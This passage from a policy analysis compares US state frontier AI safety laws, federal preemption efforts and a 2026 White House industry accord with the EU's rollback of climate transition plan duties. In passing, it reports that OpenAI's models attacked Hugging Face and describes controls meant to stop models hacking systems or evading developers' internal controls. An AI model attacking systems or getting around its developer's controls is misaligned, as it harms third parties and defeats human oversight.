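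The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that opposes state AI laws, estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Even if those assumptions are right, the figure is hardly relevant to SB 53, which places no duties on the hospitals, banks and shops that adopt AI.

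### Competitiveness

Andreas Rasche, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, told ClientEarth that supporters of Omnibus I had exaggerated the competitiveness argument. ClientEarth points to the 2024 report on the EU economy by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, which blamed high energy prices, labour shortages and missing infrastructure. This is a good reply to anyone who expects Omnibus I to revive European industry, but a weaker one to a government that wants to remove small burdens as well as large ones. ClientEarth adds that poor enforcement of EU environmental law costs about €180 billion a year, but that figure covers every kind of environmental rule, so it does not measure the value of the plan duty.

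Frank Bold argues that the duty to adopt climate transition plans would have helped European companies compete, because it would also have applied to foreign companies with large EU sales. Without it, a European company that spends money on cutting emissions can lose business to a rival that doesn't.

The same argument applies more strongly to AI, since most of the leading developers are American and sell to the same customers. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because competitors were not bound by anything similar. A law that requires every large developer to keep a safeguard removes the advantage of dropping it. The argument fails for rivals the law does not cover, such as a Chinese developer that releases its models for anyone to download. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House accordingly asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

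London also had the problem that companies can choose to list in New York instead. SB 53 would probably still apply to a developer that moved its head office out of California but kept doing business there. Giving up Californian customers would cost far more than publishing a framework.

### Legal risk and the wait before a law applies

Supporters of Omnibus I said the plan duty and the directive's common rules on compensation exposed companies to unpredictable lawsuits. ClientEarth replies that the package has made the risk worse. Companies now face different liability rules in each of the 27 member states, and a company that publishes a plan but ignores it could still face a claim for misleading the public. The second risk is real, but a company can easily avoid it by publishing a weaker plan.

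SB 53 creates little legal risk of this kind, since only the Attorney General can seek its penalties and each one is small for a company of that size. But a lawsuit against the state can also weaken an AI law, as happened in Colorado. In 2024 Colorado passed an act requiring developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI and the US Justice Department sued. Colorado replaced the act on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled and less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect. The new law relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

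Colorado's original act, Article 22, the SEC's rules and the FCA's proposed mandate were very different, but no company ever had to comply with any of them. A law is easiest to remove before companies have to comply, because its costs are still forecasts, which opponents can inflate, and its defenders have no results to show. By contrast, companies were already reporting under the EU's climate standard when the Commission proposed Omnibus I. The reporting requirement survived, though for far fewer companies, and a draft revision cut the required data points across all the EU sustainability standards by 61%.

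SB 53 took effect three months after Governor Newsom signed it, so it had been in force for seven months when Congress received a bill that could have overridden it. Illinois's audit requirement is more vulnerable because it does not begin until 2028. By then Congress may have passed a law, or developers may have persuaded Illinois to copy the weaker laws in California and New York.

AI laws have also lost many of their strongest provisions, but while they were still bills. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California dropped audits from SB 53, and New York cut its maximum fines by 90%. The EU, by contrast, passed an ambitious climate duty and then repealed it. SB 53 may last longer partly because its opponents won their main concessions before it passed.

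### Duplicated rules

Until Omnibus I, one law required large EU companies to report on a transition plan, and another required them to adopt and carry one out. The two laws overlapped less than they appeared to, because a plan reported under the first counted as adopted under the second. Frank Bold argues that the second law also had a separate purpose, closing the gap between the targets companies report and what they do.

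The states that require frontier safety frameworks have followed a common pattern, and where their deadlines for reporting an incident differ, a developer can follow the shortest. Critics who call state AI laws a patchwork often cite totals for all AI bills, which cover subjects ranging from chatbots to government purchasing. CCIA counted 1,134 such bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, pointed to a real conflict between online safety laws. Some require a company to verify users' ages, while others limit the personal data it can collect or keep for that purpose. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he also warned of heavy costs for smaller businesses. Neither point applies well to SB 53, which excludes smaller businesses from its framework requirement and doesn't forbid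 anything that New York or Illinois requires.

Duplicate audits could become a serious problem. If ten states each required a developer to hire an auditor from the state's own approved list, ten firms would examine the same framework, and each would need access to the same secrets. States could prevent this by accepting each other's audits.

### Attempts to override state law from Washington

The first and most sweeping attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium in a 2025 budget bill, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't cancel a state law by itself, as EPIC's president, Alan Butler, argued within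 days of the order.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. SB 53 would be harder to override this way, because Congress has passed no law on frontier safety that it could conflict with.

The White House has had more success with informal pressure. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that the bill was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of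 the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

Only Congress could override SB 53 outright, and its proposals have become less restrictive of state law during 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Less than two weeks later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois acts. SB 53 might have survived, depending on how courts read "new", but California could hardly have strengthened it.

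On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing that clause with a federal floor, under which state laws that protect the public better would remain in force. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, it would override California's 15 days, but a state could still set the 48-hour deadline that Newsom's expert panel recommended. A floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter on one point and looser on another, because a court would have to decide whether to compare whole acts or single provisions. Comparing single provisions would preserve more state rules but leave developers with more variation between states.

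The November 2026 elections make a broad override less likely for at least two years. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. But the president can veto a federal floor, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to overrule him. Most likely, neither side gets its law and the state acts stay in force.

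But support for state authority doesn't always extend to laws like SB 53. On 22 November, the National Governors Association called for a national framework in which the federal government would oversee risks of national and international scope, while states govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia also told the December debate that catastrophic risks crossing state lines are a federal matter. A model that helps somebody make a biological weapon poses that kind of risk. If Congress ever passes a serious frontier safety law, many defenders of state power might let it replace SB 53 and fight to keep their laws on children's safety and fraud.

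### What OpenAI wants from SB 53

Large companies usually resist new duties, but in August 2026 OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53. Engadget calls this a "surprising 180" and reports that OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024. However, SB 53 dates from 2025, and the bill OpenAI publicly opposed in 2024 was SB 1047, which would have imposed much heavier duties. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers that had signed the EU Code as complying with California's rules. OpenAI's position has changed less than Engadget suggests, since it went from opposing a strict bill and seeking an exemption from duplicate rules to supporting a mild act.

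OpenAI now describes SB 53 as an "important foundation for frontier AI safety". It asked for the monitoring duty discussed earlier and for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls. It made both requests weeks after its own models had attacked Hugging Face, so it may have expected tougher rules and wanted to influence them. It also suggested that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard, so a company can praise SB 53 and still want Congress to replace it.

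Support from some companies didn't save the EU's transition plan duty. Companies that had already started to comply had a reason to defend it, because their competitors would otherwise escape the cost. But ClientEarth warns that trade associations tend to be more hostile to strong sustainability laws than their individual members are. Legislators working on AI may see a similar split. In May 2026 the trade association CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Lawmakers who want to know what a rule would cost should ask the few developers it would cover and publish the answers.

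### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. It commits each company to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into systems
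- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also doesn't require companies to publish the audit reports. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) adds that the companies were already doing, or had already promised to do, some of what they agreed to.

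The accord complements SB 53. SB 53 requires neither an audit nor a board committee, and its rules on catastrophic risk fit poorly with a hack that injures nobody, which the accord's promise about hacking would cover. SB 53 does require publication, incident reports to the state and whistleblower protection, none of which is among the accord's four layers. Meta refused to sign the EU Code but signed the accord, which exposes it to much less than the Code would have.

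The accord's promise of outside audits is its most useful part and its vaguest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or exclude its most dangerous model from the audit. Desai's company sells AI assurance, so it would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but National Law Review identifies the same omissions. SB 315 already fills some of these gaps with rules on auditors' independence and published reports. A developer that has to meet the Illinois standard in 2028 could use it now to keep its promise under the accord.

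Politicians could still use the accord as a reason not to pass laws. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", and a legislator who opposes regulation can now say the companies have already agreed to audits. The accord's text does little to support that argument. The companies commit to the controls whether or not a law requires them, and the text states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The UK did this with voluntary climate reporting, turning the TCFD recommendations of 2017 into an FCA rule three years later.

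So far, the accord does not appear to have displaced any legal duty. California filed its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, almost seven weeks after the signing, and Trahan published her stronger version of the FRONTIER Act three days later. Developers also can't use the accord to avoid the Illinois audit, because SB 315 only accepts equivalent federal rules, and the accord isn't one. State consumer law may give the accord some force, since an attorney general could argue that a company misled the public if it advertised its commitment to independent audits but never commissioned one.
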